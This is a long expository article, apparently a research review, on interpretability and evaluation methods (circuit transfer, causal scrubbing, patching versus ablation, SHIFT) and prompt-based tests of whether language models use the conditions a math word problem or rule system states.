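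A second problem, which more data wouldn't fix, is that ACDC keeps or drops a connection for all tokens at once. Suppose a deployment model used one attention head to read the reviewer's line in one version of the task and the banner line in another. The same connections would appear in both circuits, and each circuit would transfer perfectly. Successful transfer is therefore evidence that two versions use the same parts, but those parts may be reading different conditions in each version.

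The converse also holds. Two circuits that look different may depend on exactly the same conditions, as the copying circuits apparently did.

### Several mechanisms in one dataset

Other changes to a task affect transfer much more than word frequency does. Rai and colleagues, who found a single faithful circuit for a mixed dataset of arithmetic and box-matching, also looked for multiple mechanisms within individual tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, such as IOI with two or three people, and found a circuit for each variant in up to three models. They counted a transfer as failed when a circuit was less faithful on another variant than that variant's own circuit was, by more than sampling error would explain.

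| Task | Pairs of variants | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Matching objects to boxes | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The 86 one-way results are hard to interpret because one mechanism may include the other, or the two may partly overlap. Bayat Makou and colleagues also found a one-way pattern, even though the mechanism was apparently the same. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the two more common bands, while circuits from the more common bands scored only 71.7% on the rarer ones. They attribute this to the circuits for rare words being larger. Size can't explain Rai and colleagues' results in the same way, because all their circuits contained the top 5% of connections. But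 a circuit of fixed size may leave out connections that matter little on one variant and a lot on another.

The seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred are the best evidence for separate mechanisms. Their median overlap was 0.45. In the other pairs, overlap would have been a poor guide to whether one or both circuits transferred, since its median was 0.55 when one did and 0.54 when both did.

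A model can use different mechanisms on two versions of a task and still rely on the same condition. In the box task, the model reads a list of objects and their boxes and has to name the object in a given box. For Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for retrieving the first object on the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that position and 0.27 on the eighth. An object's position on the list doesn't affect which answer is right. Qwen may well use different components for the start and end of the list and still look up the correct box each time.

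Rai and colleagues also tried to separate mechanisms without labelling the variants. They scored how much each connection mattered for each example, grouped examples with similar scores and found a circuit for each group. Across the seven pairs, between 87% and 100% of examples fell into groups dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random grouping. Different groups' circuits clearly explained different variants in four pairs, and less clearly in a fifth. Random groups also showed some separation in two pairs. For the remaining pairs, the method did not consistently find more structure than random grouping, so it is more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for settling them.

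Wording can produce similar groups. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* identified the most important connections for individual prompts. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the prompt templates fell into two clusters based on these connections. The paper concludes that different templates trigger different circuits, and warns that editing a circuit found with one template may not have the intended effect on others. However, the clusters are evidence only about structure, and the word-frequency results show that structure alone can mislead. Running each cluster's circuit on the other's prompts would be a more direct test.

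### Are circuits specific to their tasks?

If a circuit explains how a model does one task, it shouldn't explain unrelated tasks equally well. Test results depend on whether the researcher runs the circuit or ablates it. When Bayat Makou and colleagues ran their copying circuits on subject–verb agreement, accuracy was at most 17% in the smallest model and 7% in the others. The agreement circuit they tried on copying scored zero. But Li and Subramani found that ablating a task's own circuit hurt performance on that task little more than ablating another task's circuit did.

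These results are compatible because two tasks can each need their own connections and also depend on the same general-purpose components. Removing either task's circuit then damages performance on both tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, Li and Subramani found 17 components that appeared in the circuits for all six of their tasks, 14 of which were whole MLP layers.

They also built circuits from individual MLP neurons, which were much more specific to their task. Ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by 27 to 29 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit did. But the neurons varied from one example to the next, while the whole components were more consistent, though not specific to the task. Under one discovery method, components that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up a median of 89% of each example's circuit, compared with 4% for neurons.

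The discovery method made an even bigger difference. Two methods applied to the same task produced component circuits with an average overlap of 0.23, while one of those methods applied to two different tasks produced circuits with an overlap of 0.56. A researcher comparing circuits from two papers could easily mistake a difference in method for a difference in mechanism.

### Circuits that survive changes to the dataset

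Researchers can reduce this variation by repeating the search and keeping only what recurs. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, turned this into a guarantee. Their method deletes each example from the dataset with probability p, runs any discovery method on the remainder, and repeats this 1,000 times. It includes a component only if it can be confident that the component would appear in more than a share τ of such runs. With 99.9% confidence, its decisions then stay the same after any r additions, removals or replacements of examples, where

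r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down.

With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, the method guarantees stability against only one change (r = 1). To guarantee it against five changes at the same τ, each run would have to delete about 89% of the examples, so the method needs a large dataset.

The resulting circuits were smaller. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the stable circuit needed 12.9% of connections to reach perfect accuracy, while the ordinary one needed 30%. On a harder version with unfamiliar prompts, the stable circuit scored 91% and the ordinary one 85%, at nearly the same size. In an image classifier, the units the method left out of the "digital watch" circuit responded mostly to hands and wrists, which often appear with watches. The reported gains in image accuracy are less informative, because Anani and colleagues tested each circuit only on images of its own class. A circuit biased towards answering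 "digital watch" would score well on images of digital watches.

This method can filter out a cue that affects the search in some samples but not in others. It wouldn't filter out the deployment banner, because the banner and the approval would still match about as often after random deletion. If a model follows "A and C", the components that carry the banner should appear in almost every run. The guarantee also covers changes that a researcher would want to affect the result. With r = 5, adding five requests in which the banner and the approval disagree would leave every certified component in place.

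## Which internal component carries a condition?

A transfer test can show that two versions of a task use the same attention head without showing whether that head responds to the approval or the banner. To find out, a researcher can copy the head's activity between runs that differ in a chosen condition and compare the output with a prediction made in advance.

### Copying one condition at a time

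Researchers call this an interchange intervention. It uses activation patching to test whether the component carries a particular condition. If it does, copying its activity should affect the rest of the network as if that condition had changed.

Suppose a researcher suspects that X, an attention head in the deployment model, carries the reviewer's approval to the final token. The researcher starts with a run in which the tests pass (A), the reviewer approves (B) and the banner is on (C), so the model deploys. The researcher then replaces X's activity with its activity from a donor run that differs in one condition, and recomputes everything after X.

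| Difference in the donor run | X carries the approval in "A and B" | X carries the banner in "A and C" | X carries the finished decision "A and B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer refuses | hold | deploy | hold |
| Banner is off | deploy | hold | deploy |
| Tests fail | deploy | deploy | hold |

The first two copies distinguish the approval from the banner but not from the finished decision, because a refusal changes both the approval and the decision. The third copy distinguishes these two, because failed tests change the decision but not the approval.

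Another pair of runs gives stronger evidence. In the receiving run, the tests pass but the reviewer refuses, and in the donor run, the reviewer approves but the tests fail. The banner is off in both, and the model doesn't deploy in either. If X carries the approval, copying it from the donor run into the receiving run combines an approval with passing tests, and the model should deploy. Copying X can't have transferred a decision to deploy, because neither run contained one.

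If none of these copies changes the output, X and a second component may still both carry the approval, so the researcher should also try copying both together. If changing the approval and changing the banner both matter, X may carry the two conditions along different directions in its activity. Copying a single direction could separate them, but a search for such directions can find links that the network doesn't normally use, as Sutter and colleagues showed.

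### Replacing everything the explanation allows

An interchange intervention changes a condition and checks that the output changes as predicted. Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, instead keeps the supposed conditions fixed, replaces everything else and checks that performance does not drop. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* summarises causal scrubbing as two requirements. If an explanation treats two values of a component as meaning the same thing, they must be interchangeable. If it treats a component as irrelevant, the component's value must be replaceable with any value it takes on normal data.

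Suppose the explanation is that head X carries the approval, head Y carries the test result, and a later MLP combines them. For each input, the researcher replaces X's activity with its activity on a random input that has the same approval status, and Y's activity with its activity on a random input that has the same test result. Activity in irrelevant components is replaced with activity from unrelated inputs. The MLP then recomputes its output. If the explanation is right, the model's answer should stay the same.

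Comparing each answer after scrubbing with the model's original answer can reveal a wrong explanation that average accuracy misses. Suppose the model really follows "A and C", and X carries the banner. When the three conditions are independent, the replacement banner differs from the original half the time, which changes the answer whenever the tests pass. Scrubbing therefore changes 25% of the model's answers, but accuracy stays at 75% because one irrelevant banner has replaced another. On data like the training data, about 2% of answers change (0.5 × 2 × 0.98 × 0.02) and accuracy stays at 99%, so the error is much easier to detect on the independent inputs.

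### Networks with almost no connections

*Weight-sparse transformers* describes small models that OpenAI researchers trained on Python code with most of the weights forced to zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that could still do the task when every other node was held at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than circuits from ordinary models with similar performance on the training data.

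One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron responds to either kind of opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and the second's to copy its type. Changing the type should therefore flip the sign of the second signal but leave the first active. The circuit needs both neurons, but only the second distinguishes the condition's two values, double and single.

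The researchers say their circuits are not fully faithful by the standard of causal scrubbing. To test the first requirement, they allowed each node only two possible values. This worked for some tasks but not others, partly because some nodes need more than two values. For example, one node distinguishes text outside a list, inside a list, and inside a nested list. The researchers also did not meet the second requirement, because they set irrelevant nodes to a fixed average instead of a randomly chosen normal value. In early experiments, random values were much harder for a circuit to tolerate.

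They argue that using averages is still a reasonable test. If a circuit depends on a supposedly irrelevant node, an unusual value there should harm performance more often than help it. They also removed each circuit from the full network, and performance fell sharply. They took the averages from the general training data rather than the task's own inputs, so an average is less likely to preserve a condition shared by every test prompt.

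Their best evidence comes from predicting the model's mistakes. In another task, the model has to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is nested. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, and a later head treats a high average as a sign of nesting. The task requires the nesting depth, but the average also depends on the length of the list and on brackets elsewhere.

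The researchers predicted two errors from this and confirmed both in the full model. An unmatched bracket in an earlier code comment made the model close a flat list as if it were nested. Making a nested list very long diluted the average, so the model closed the list as if it were flat. Long lists also caused this error in ordinary models of similar ability. These tests found irrelevant features that change the output, which the faithfulness score on the original task could not have revealed. However, the method relies on sparse models, which need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability.

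### A circuit with two known conditions

Ablation results are easier to interpret when the researcher already knows how the circuit works. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) wrote a circuit with two conditions directly into the weights of a 12-layer language model. The circuit should promote a target word only when the current token is a trigger word and a context word appeared in the previous 48 tokens.

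An MLP can't access earlier tokens, so Oskin modified an attention head to find the context word and write a marker into the current token's residual stream. A unit in a later MLP then combined the marker with the trigger word. Unusually, each unit in this model computed two numbers between 0 and 1, called operands. The relevant output was proportional to their product, so it was large only when both operands were close to 1, much like an AND.

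Oskin tried six sets of words at three depths and five strengths, 90 attempts in all. An attempt passed if the target word reached the model's top ten predictions where both conditions held and stayed out of the top ten elsewhere, and if the model's loss on ordinary text rose by less than 10%.

The "conditional ratio" measures how much the context word matters when the trigger is present. It appears to be the target's rank when the trigger occurs without the context word, divided by its rank when both occur. A related measure in the same paper is calculated this way, with ranks of 4,970 and 29 giving a separation of 171. A ratio of 1 would mean the context word makes no difference.

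| Version of the circuit | Attempts that passed, out of 90 | Conditional ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Complete circuit | 31 | 17.65 |
| Attention head left unmodified | 1 | 1.24 |
| Second operand held open | 8 | 18.49 |
| Both signals added in one operand, with a threshold | 18 | 9.74 |
| Both signals added in a conventional model, with a threshold | 28 | 194.5 |

Leaving the head unmodified brought the ratio close to 1, which confirms that the head carries the context word. Holding the second operand open left the ratio almost unchanged, so Oskin concludes that this operand doesn't sharpen the condition. But the number of passes fell from 31 to 8, because the circuit now promoted the target wherever the context word had appeared, even without the trigger.

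The ratio doesn't show this because the trigger is present in both cases being compared. The second operand apparently detected the trigger, although Oskin says it was designed to read the marker. If it had read the marker, holding it open should have brought the ratio close to 1. A researcher could make the same mistake with the deployment model by comparing only inputs where the tests pass. Ablating the component that carries the test result might then appear to have no effect.

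The unusual units weren't essential, since a conventional model that added both signals in one unit passed nearly as often and had a much higher ratio. In both designs, the context word could reach the MLP only through attention.

Oskin also traced an effect through a unit that had developed in training. This unit, in layer 10, promotes the word "around". Adding the direction that activates it to the residual stream at layer 8 moved "around" from rank 1,116 to rank 32. With the unit ablated, the same addition moved the word only from 981 to 869. The share of the effect that passed through the unit was therefore

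1 − (981 − 869) / (1,116 − 32) = 0.90

The share was 0.86 across 12 such units. This is good evidence of the route an artificial signal takes, but it doesn't show which facts in ordinary text activate the units.

### Attending to a condition without using it

A researcher might instead look for heads that attend to the words stating a condition. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested whether such heads matter in three language models with about a billion active parameters each: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. For each task, Xu selected heads with the expected attention pattern and replaced each head's output with its average. As a control, Xu did the same to ten random sets containing the same number of heads from the same layers.

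The tasks included IOI (choosing between names such as Mary and John), completing a date range such as "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year, and continuing a sequence such as the days of the week. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with the standard deviation across the random sets.

| Task and model | Selected heads attend to | Selected heads ablated | Random heads ablated |
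|---|---|---|---|
| Later year, Pythia | the starting year | −69 | 0 ± 0 |
| IOI, OLMoE | the right name | −18 | −0.5 ± 5.1 |
| IOI, Pythia | the right name | +7 | +2.7 ± 4.0 |
| Next in sequence, OLMo | the latest item | −81 | −57.5 ± 18.1 |

In the first two rows, the heads with the expected pattern matter much more than random heads. In the third, ablating the heads that attend to the right name slightly improves Pythia's accuracy, which Xu attributes to earlier layers having already computed the answer. The last row has the largest drop, but it is much weaker evidence than the first two because all five selected heads are in the first layer, where removing almost any five heads seriously harms performance.

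Heads selected by their attention patterns can even interfere with the task. Xu gave Pythia prompts stating where two people live, followed by a question about one of them. Ablating the five heads that best fitted the expected attention pattern raised accuracy from 49.0% to 86.4%, and ablating any one of the five alone also raised it. These heads attended to the wrong city nearly as much as to the right one, and four of them attended mainly to the first token of the prompt. When Xu excluded heads like these, the selection produced a different five, and ablating those lowered accuracy by 16.2 points. The same filter failed on OLMo because it excluded heads that the task needed, so Xu recommends ablating heads individually.

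Accuracy can also miss a component's effect. When Xu ablated the heads in OLMoE that attend to the subject's name in IOI, accuracy barely changed, but the average logit difference between the right name and the subject's name fell from 3.95 to 0.95. The ablation shrank the gap between the two logits, usually without changing which was higher.

### Encoding a condition without using it

Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, found a similar gap between what probes can decode and what affects the output. They studied a 27-million-parameter network that solves puzzles by repeatedly updating two internal states. In Sudoku, probes on one of these states were about 88% accurate at detecting whether a cell broke the row, column or box rule. If violations were rare, though, a probe that always predicted "no violation" would also do well, so the figure is impressive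 only if they are common.

To test whether the network uses this information, they removed the probe's direction from the state:

z ← z − (z · w)w

Here z is the state and w is a vector of length 1 along the probe's direction. The subtraction removes the state's component along that direction and leaves the rest unchanged. This had a small effect on the answers, similar to removing a random direction, whereas zeroing the whole state at every step lowered accuracy on individual cells by 19.3 points. The network therefore doesn't depend much on the direction the probe found. It could still use rule violations if it also encodes them in other directions, or in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

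They then tried a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite internal activity as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers often find these directions, called features, easier to interpret than neurons. Removing the 50 most active features lowered Sudoku accuracy by 3.63 points, while removing 50 random ones lowered it by 3.40. In a version of the network trained with a different method, the drops were 29.64 and 29.63 points.

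Rodrigues and Kang interpret this as evidence that the computation is spread widely across the state. The autoencoder itself may also have caused much of the damage, because the intervention replaces the original state with an imperfect reconstruction, which would harm both conditions equally. Running the network on the reconstruction with no features removed would show how much of the drop this explains. The features were also ranked by activity, and a very active feature may have little effect on the answer.

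### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Selecting features by their effect on the output can work better. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used this approach to remove a spurious correlate, gender, from a classifier that distinguishes professors from nurses. All the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women. Gender therefore predicted the label as well as profession did, and the training examples didn't determine which one the classifier was supposed to use.

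Their method, SHIFT, has three steps:

1. Estimate how much each sparse-autoencoder feature affects the classifier's output, and keep the ones with the largest effects.
2. Have a person inspect what activates each of these features and decide whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero, and optionally retrain the classifier on the same biased data with those features still removed.

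They then tested the classifier on data with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. "Matches gender" is how often the classifier predicts the profession that went with the person's gender in training, so 50% would mean no relationship. The last column gives the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

| Classifier | Correct profession | Matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
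| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT with retraining did almost as well as training on balanced data, even though gender predicted profession perfectly in the labelled examples it used. A person supplied the missing information by judging which features were relevant. If the banner had always matched the approval in the deployment example, a researcher could use the same approach, provided the autoencoder had separate features for each.

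The task may be too easy to show that SHIFT can remove more complicated conditions, as Tim Hua objected in a 2025 post, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*. Biographies reveal gender largely through single words such as "she" and "his". Hua found that it was enough to remove gender features immediately after the model converts tokens into vectors, before any layer has combined information from different words, to correct the classifier. So deleting or replacing the gendered words in the text might work about as well as editing the model.

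The objection limits what the experiment shows about internal mechanisms, but it doesn't undermine the measured improvement. A better test would use a spurious condition that no single word reveals, such as whether two dates in a document match. An autoencoder that had learned only features for individual words couldn't remove that condition.

### Why patching and ablation disagree

*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) shows that patching and ablating the same component can have very different effects. In the simplest case, each component adds a number to a score, and the sign of the total determines the answer. If a component contributes r in the receiving run and d in the donor run, patching changes the score by d − r, and ablation changes it by −r.

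Suppose the tests pass and two components carry the approval. Each adds +1 if the reviewer approves and −0.5 if the reviewer refuses. The model deploys if the total is positive, so it deploys when the reviewer approves (+2) and holds when the reviewer refuses (−1). The table shows what happens to a refused request when the researcher changes one component.

| Replacement for one component's value | New value | Total score | Answer |
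|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.5 | −1 | hold |
| Zero | 0 | −0.5 | hold |
| Average of approved and refused requests | 0.25 | −0.25 | hold |
| Value from an approved request | 1 | 0.5 | deploy |

Patching in either component's activation from an approved request changes the answer, because one component carrying an approval is enough. Replacing either activation with zero or an average changes nothing, because the other component is enough to preserve the refusal. Both results are correct, although the first makes each component seem able to control the decision alone and the second makes each seem unnecessary.

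The example also shows why the type of ablation matters. If half of all requests are approved, substituting a value from a random request would change the answer half the time, while substituting zero or the average never would. This is one reason a circuit can pass average ablation but fail causal scrubbing. In a larger network, an unusual value can also disrupt later components, as zeros apparently did in the word-frequency experiments by Bayat Makou and colleagues.

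Khemais found the same disagreement in a small trained transformer. The network's input was a list of key–value pairs, followed by a marker and a token. One marker meant "look up this token", and the other meant "translate this token with a fixed table, then look up the result". The marker was a required condition because it determined how the network should use the token.

Patching the first layer's MLP between the two formats changed the answer in 85% of cases. With the weights feeding that MLP ablated, the network still answered correctly on 57% of inputs that required translation. Nearly all of its wrong answers were what it would have given without translating. The ablation mostly preserved the network's ability to look things up but often removed its response to the marker.

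Ablating more components can reverse an effect instead of strengthening it. In another of these networks, ablating one attention head made the network translate the token on 93% of the inputs where it should not have. When the MLP in the same layer was ablated as well, the network failed to translate on 97.7% of the inputs where it should have. In each case, the network remained at least 96% correct on the other format. Running only one of these ablations could have led to a wrong conclusion about what the head does by default.

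Oskin found a related problem when removing components in order of their contribution to a prediction. Across six small models, 11% to 28% of predictions changed when some components were removed, then changed back when more were removed. A search that stops at the first changed answer can therefore give a different result from one that continues.

A researcher can address much of this by patching in both directions, using more than one kind of ablation, and reporting the results along with the replacement values. If patching has a large effect but ablation has a small one, it makes sense to ablate several candidate components together. In the example above, zeroing both components leaves the score at 0, so it carries no information about the approval.

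### Explanations that fit equally well

Even perfect results can fit more than one explanation. One explanation might be that a component stores the number of required conditions that are true (0, 1 or 2), and the model deploys when the number is 2. Another is that the component stores only the final decision, "deploy" or "hold". Under the first explanation, causal scrubbing can exchange an input where only the tests pass with one where only the reviewer approves. The second also allows it to exchange either of these with an input where neither condition is true. The answer is "hold" for all three inputs, so both explanations pass.

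The component's activity could show whether it counts true conditions or only detects when both are true, because only a counter needs different values for zero and one true conditions. The distinction may not matter for the deployment question, since the output depends on the tests and the approval either way. It would matter if later training changed the rule to require only one condition, because a counter would already distinguish one true condition from none.

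Vague explanations also pass causal scrubbing more easily. If a head carries only the approval, the claim that it carries both the approval and the banner will pass too, because every replacement preserves both. A claim that every component carries the entire input could never fail, because it allows no informative replacements. The researcher should therefore also test the narrower claim that the head carries only the approval. If that claim passes while the banner varies freely, there is no evidence for including the banner.

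Several circuits can also reproduce the same answers, as in the two-node network from *The Dead Salmons*. In the two-component example, setting either component to zero gives a score of +1 for approved requests and −0.5 for refused ones, so each component alone is a circuit that gets every answer right.

This ambiguity may be harmless if the question is only which condition the network uses, because both circuits carry the approval and neither carries the banner. It matters more when someone wants to edit the network. If both components carried the banner instead, removing the one in the discovered circuit would leave the other, and the model could still deploy code that the reviewer had refused.

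## Do language models answer from the conditions a problem states?

Ablation and patching require access to a model's internal activity, which companies rarely give outsiders for their strongest models. But anyone who can use a model can edit a prompt and compare the answers. Math word problems suit this test because they state their conditions in ordinary sentences and usually have one right answer.

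### One problem, two changes

Suppose Ali has 21 dollars and Leila gives him half of her 100 dollars. Ali then has 71 dollars. The answer depends on three conditions: Ali's amount, Leila's amount and the share she gives away.

If the problem no longer states Leila's amount, Ali has 21 dollars plus half of an unknown sum. A model that works from the stated conditions should note in its output that Leila's amount is missing, or request it. If the model answers 71, it has used 100 dollars as Leila's amount, and that number did not come from the problem.

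Adding "Leila's brother has 60 dollars" to the original problem leaves the correct answer at 71. A model that answered 101 would apparently have halved the 160 dollars that Leila and her brother have together.

*CogMath* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applies both kinds of change, and seven others, to three sets of problems: 1,319 school problems from the GSM8K dataset, 5,000 competition problems from the MATH dataset, and 6,353 exam questions from Chinese exercise books. GPT-4 wrote the variants and checked most of them. The study tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V2.5, Llama 3 8B, Llama 2 13B and Mixtral 8x7B, and later added DeepSeek-R1 on GSM8K and MATH. The table gives pass rates on GSM8K for the three models with published results for each test.

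| Change to the problem | To pass, the model must | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reword it | give the original answer | 88.6% | 73.0% | 77.3% |
| Scramble the word order | not give the original answer | 69.2% | 74.1% | 73.0% |
| Remove a required condition | not give the original answer | 65.7% | 72.8% | 98.5% |
| Add an irrelevant condition | give the original answer | 94.6% | 81.6% | 82.1% |
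| Pose a similar problem | solve it | 93.0% | 83.3% | 89.0% |
| Change the numbers | solve it | 92.1% | 79.2% | 87.3% |
| Redefine a term, such as "half" | use the new definition | 79.2% | 58.9% | 67.2% |
| Ask about an intermediate step | explain it | 97.6% | 89.9% | 90.7% |
| Give the answer but hide a number | work out the number | 82.8% | 66.8% | 78.6% |

GPT-4 gave the original answer to about a third of the problems that supposedly lacked a required condition. Gemini almost never did, but this doesn't show that it detected the missing condition, because any other response counts as a pass, including one based on an invented number. A model too weak to solve the original problem would usually pass too. Liu and colleagues partly controlled for this by also scoring each model on only the problems it had solved. GPT-4 and the other stronger models still did worse than the two Llama models,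 but a model whose answers change with any small edit would also score well.

The irrelevant conditions barely affected GPT-4, which solved 95.4% of the original problems. Many of these conditions were probably easy to dismiss. The one added to Ali's problem was that he had counted his money twice. The example that showed GPT-4 how to write such conditions included a statement that the added fact didn't affect the price.

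The separate pass rates are only a rough guide. The first four tests make up a "comprehension" stage, which GPT-4 reportedly passed on 85.1% of GSM8K problems. If passing the stage means passing all four tests, that figure should be no higher than 69.2%, GPT-4's pass rate on the scrambled-word test. In addition, the published example of a missing condition removes both Ali's and Leila's amounts, although the test is meant to remove only one.

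### From unrelated sentences to plausible ones

Tests with irrelevant conditions became common after *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The researchers took 100 problems from GSM8K and added one irrelevant sentence at a time. They produced 58,052 variants by changing the sentence's topic, the people it mentioned and the size of its number. They tested two OpenAI models, Codex and GPT-3.5. Of the original problems that a model could solve, it solved at most 18% consistently across all types of added sentence.

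This measure is strict because one wrong answer makes the whole problem count as a failure. A model with an independent 95% chance of getting each of 40 variants right would get all 40 right only 13% of the time. Comparing types of sentence is more informative. The size of the number made little difference, but overlap with the wording of the original problem mattered.

Adding an obviously unrelated sentence to a problem is a weak test because a model can reject it without working out what the answer depends on. If a problem about cats in a pet shop also mentions the humidity, the model can simply ignore the humidity. In *Iterative LLM-Based Generation and Refinement of Distracting Conditions in Math Word Problems*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier datasets for using such sentences. They argue that a good distractor should concern something already in the problem, have a numerical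 relationship to it, and include no wording that marks it as irrelevant. In one of their problems, Albert eats two large pizzas of 16 slices and two small ones of 8, and the distractor says that a medium pizza has 12 slices. The answer is still 48, but a model that also counted the medium pizza's slices would get it wrong.

Another of their problems could test both kinds of condition. Tina earns 18 dollars an hour, and one and a half times that for each hour past eight in a shift. The distractor is a deduction of 2 dollars for any shift under four hours. She works 10 hours a day for five days, so the deduction never applies and she earns 990 dollars. If a researcher changed the 10 hours to 3, the deduction would become a required condition and the right answer would be 260 dollars. A model that had only learned to skip such clauses would output 270 dollars.

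Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, controlled relevance more precisely. They used a program to generate each problem from a graph that linked every quantity to the ones needed to calculate it, so they knew which quantities the answer required. They added between 1 and 15 irrelevant quantities. On problems with five steps, the share of solutions with every step correct fell from 26% to 2% for GPT-4.1 and from 43% to 19% for Grok-3-Beta.

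Accuracy fell less for final answers than for the steps. One reason may be that the arithmetic was modulo 5 (so 4 × 4 equals 1), which left only five possible answers and made lucky guesses common. The extra sentences also made the problems longer, so separating the effect of distraction from that of length would require a control with filler of the same length.

More recent models remain sensitive to plausible distractors. *DAGGER* (2026) tested models on word problems in Bangla. Facts about a person or thing related to the subject of the question caused the highest error rates, from 46% to 94% across types of model, compared with 24% to 81% for facts about an irrelevant attribute. Models specialised for reasoning did better overall, but distractors still lowered their accuracy by 14 to 20 percentage points.

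### What models do when a condition is missing

CogMath's scoring hides what a model does when it doesn't give the original answer. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, sort responses into five types. If Leila's amount is missing, a model can:

- invent an amount without saying so
- state an assumed amount and use it
- say that the problem can't be solved
- answer "21 dollars plus half of Leila's money"
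- ask how much Leila had

CogMath would pass all five, unless the invented or assumed amount happened to be 100 dollars.

A model can also recognise that information is missing and answer anyway. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, used a language model to check whether the written reasoning of two open models recognised that information was missing. A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 recognised this in 45.3% of cases but declined to answer in only 18.6%. For Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, the figures were 52.9% and 21.1%. Both models therefore answered in about 60% of the cases where they had recognised that information was missing.

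Training the models to judge whether a question was answerable before trying to solve it raised the share of refusals to 88.5% and 72.4%. The training also lowered accuracy on complete problems, from 91.8% to 86.8% for the DeepSeek model and from 97.5% to 93.4% for Qwen.

Deleting a sentence doesn't always remove a required condition, since the rest of the problem may imply the same fact. *Pause or Fabricate?* (2026) deletes one sentence that contains a number, then uses a language model to judge whether the problem is still solvable. The sentence counts as essential if the problem is no longer solvable, and as redundant if it still is. These labels depend on another model's judgement, but the redundant deletions are a useful control, because a model that refuses to answer any shortened problem would fail on them.

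### Naming the inputs that mattered

Another way to test a model is to ask it which conditions an outcome depended on. *TempoBench* (Holzer, Fishell and colleagues, 2025) does this with systems whose rules are completely specified. One is a code-review bot much like the deployment example. It lets a change proceed to review only if the tests pass and a reviewer approves, and otherwise holds it. If the tests pass but the reviewer hasn't approved, the lack of approval is enough to guarantee "hold", so a model that also names the test result has included an unnecessary condition. If the change is already in review, the next output is "hold" regardless of the inputs.

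Models did two tasks on 1,500 examples. In the first, they traced the system's states and outputs from its rules and inputs. In the second, they named the smallest set of inputs that guaranteed a given output, and a program had already worked out the correct set. An example can have more than one smallest set, for instance when the tests fail and the reviewer refuses, but accepting every valid set changed no score by more than 2.6 points.

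The table shows how often the models got a step right. For the naming task, it includes only steps where at least one input was needed.

| Model | Tracing correct | Naming correct | Share of named inputs that were needed | Share of needed inputs that were named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.6% | 32.8% | 63.8% | 66.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.7% | 24.6% | 47.9% | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 75.3% | 21.0% | 47.2% | 90.3% |
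| DeepSeek V3.2 | 78.6% | 24.4% | 48.2% | 98.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, extended reasoning | 77.8% | 24.8% | 66.1% | 42.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96.0% | 32.1% | 65.4% | 62.3% |

Haiku and the two DeepSeek models without extended reasoning named nearly every necessary input and about as many unnecessary ones. DeepSeek V3.2 often did this by copying the whole condition from the relevant rule. With extended reasoning, it named fewer unnecessary inputs but missed more than half of the necessary ones.

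Holzer and colleagues also hid three quarters of the rules. Without extended reasoning, V3.2's tracing accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.8%, but its naming accuracy fell only from 24.4% to 21.0%. They conclude that V3.2 wasn't using the rules to work out which inputs mattered. The result fits that explanation, but naming accuracy was already low and had little room to fall.

Answers in the wrong format scored zero, which may account for some of the errors. With extended reasoning, V3.2 got 77.8% of individual steps and 77.4% of whole traces right. Because these figures are so close, most of its correctly formatted answers were very likely right at every step. The scores may also understate what current models can do, since stronger models have appeared since Sonnet 4.6, the newest Claude model in the table.

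A model that scores poorly at naming the required conditions may still use them to produce its output. To trace the code-review bot correctly on varied inputs, a model has to respond to the tests and the approval, even if it can't identify which of them mattered. A model might also name approval as the condition that decides a deployment while basing its own answer on the banner.

A researcher could check for both by asking the model which conditions decided its answer, then changing each condition in a separate conversation. The conditions the model named should be the ones that altered the answer when changed. The conversations should be separate because a model that has just named the approval may be more likely to follow it.

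### Competing explanations for a failure

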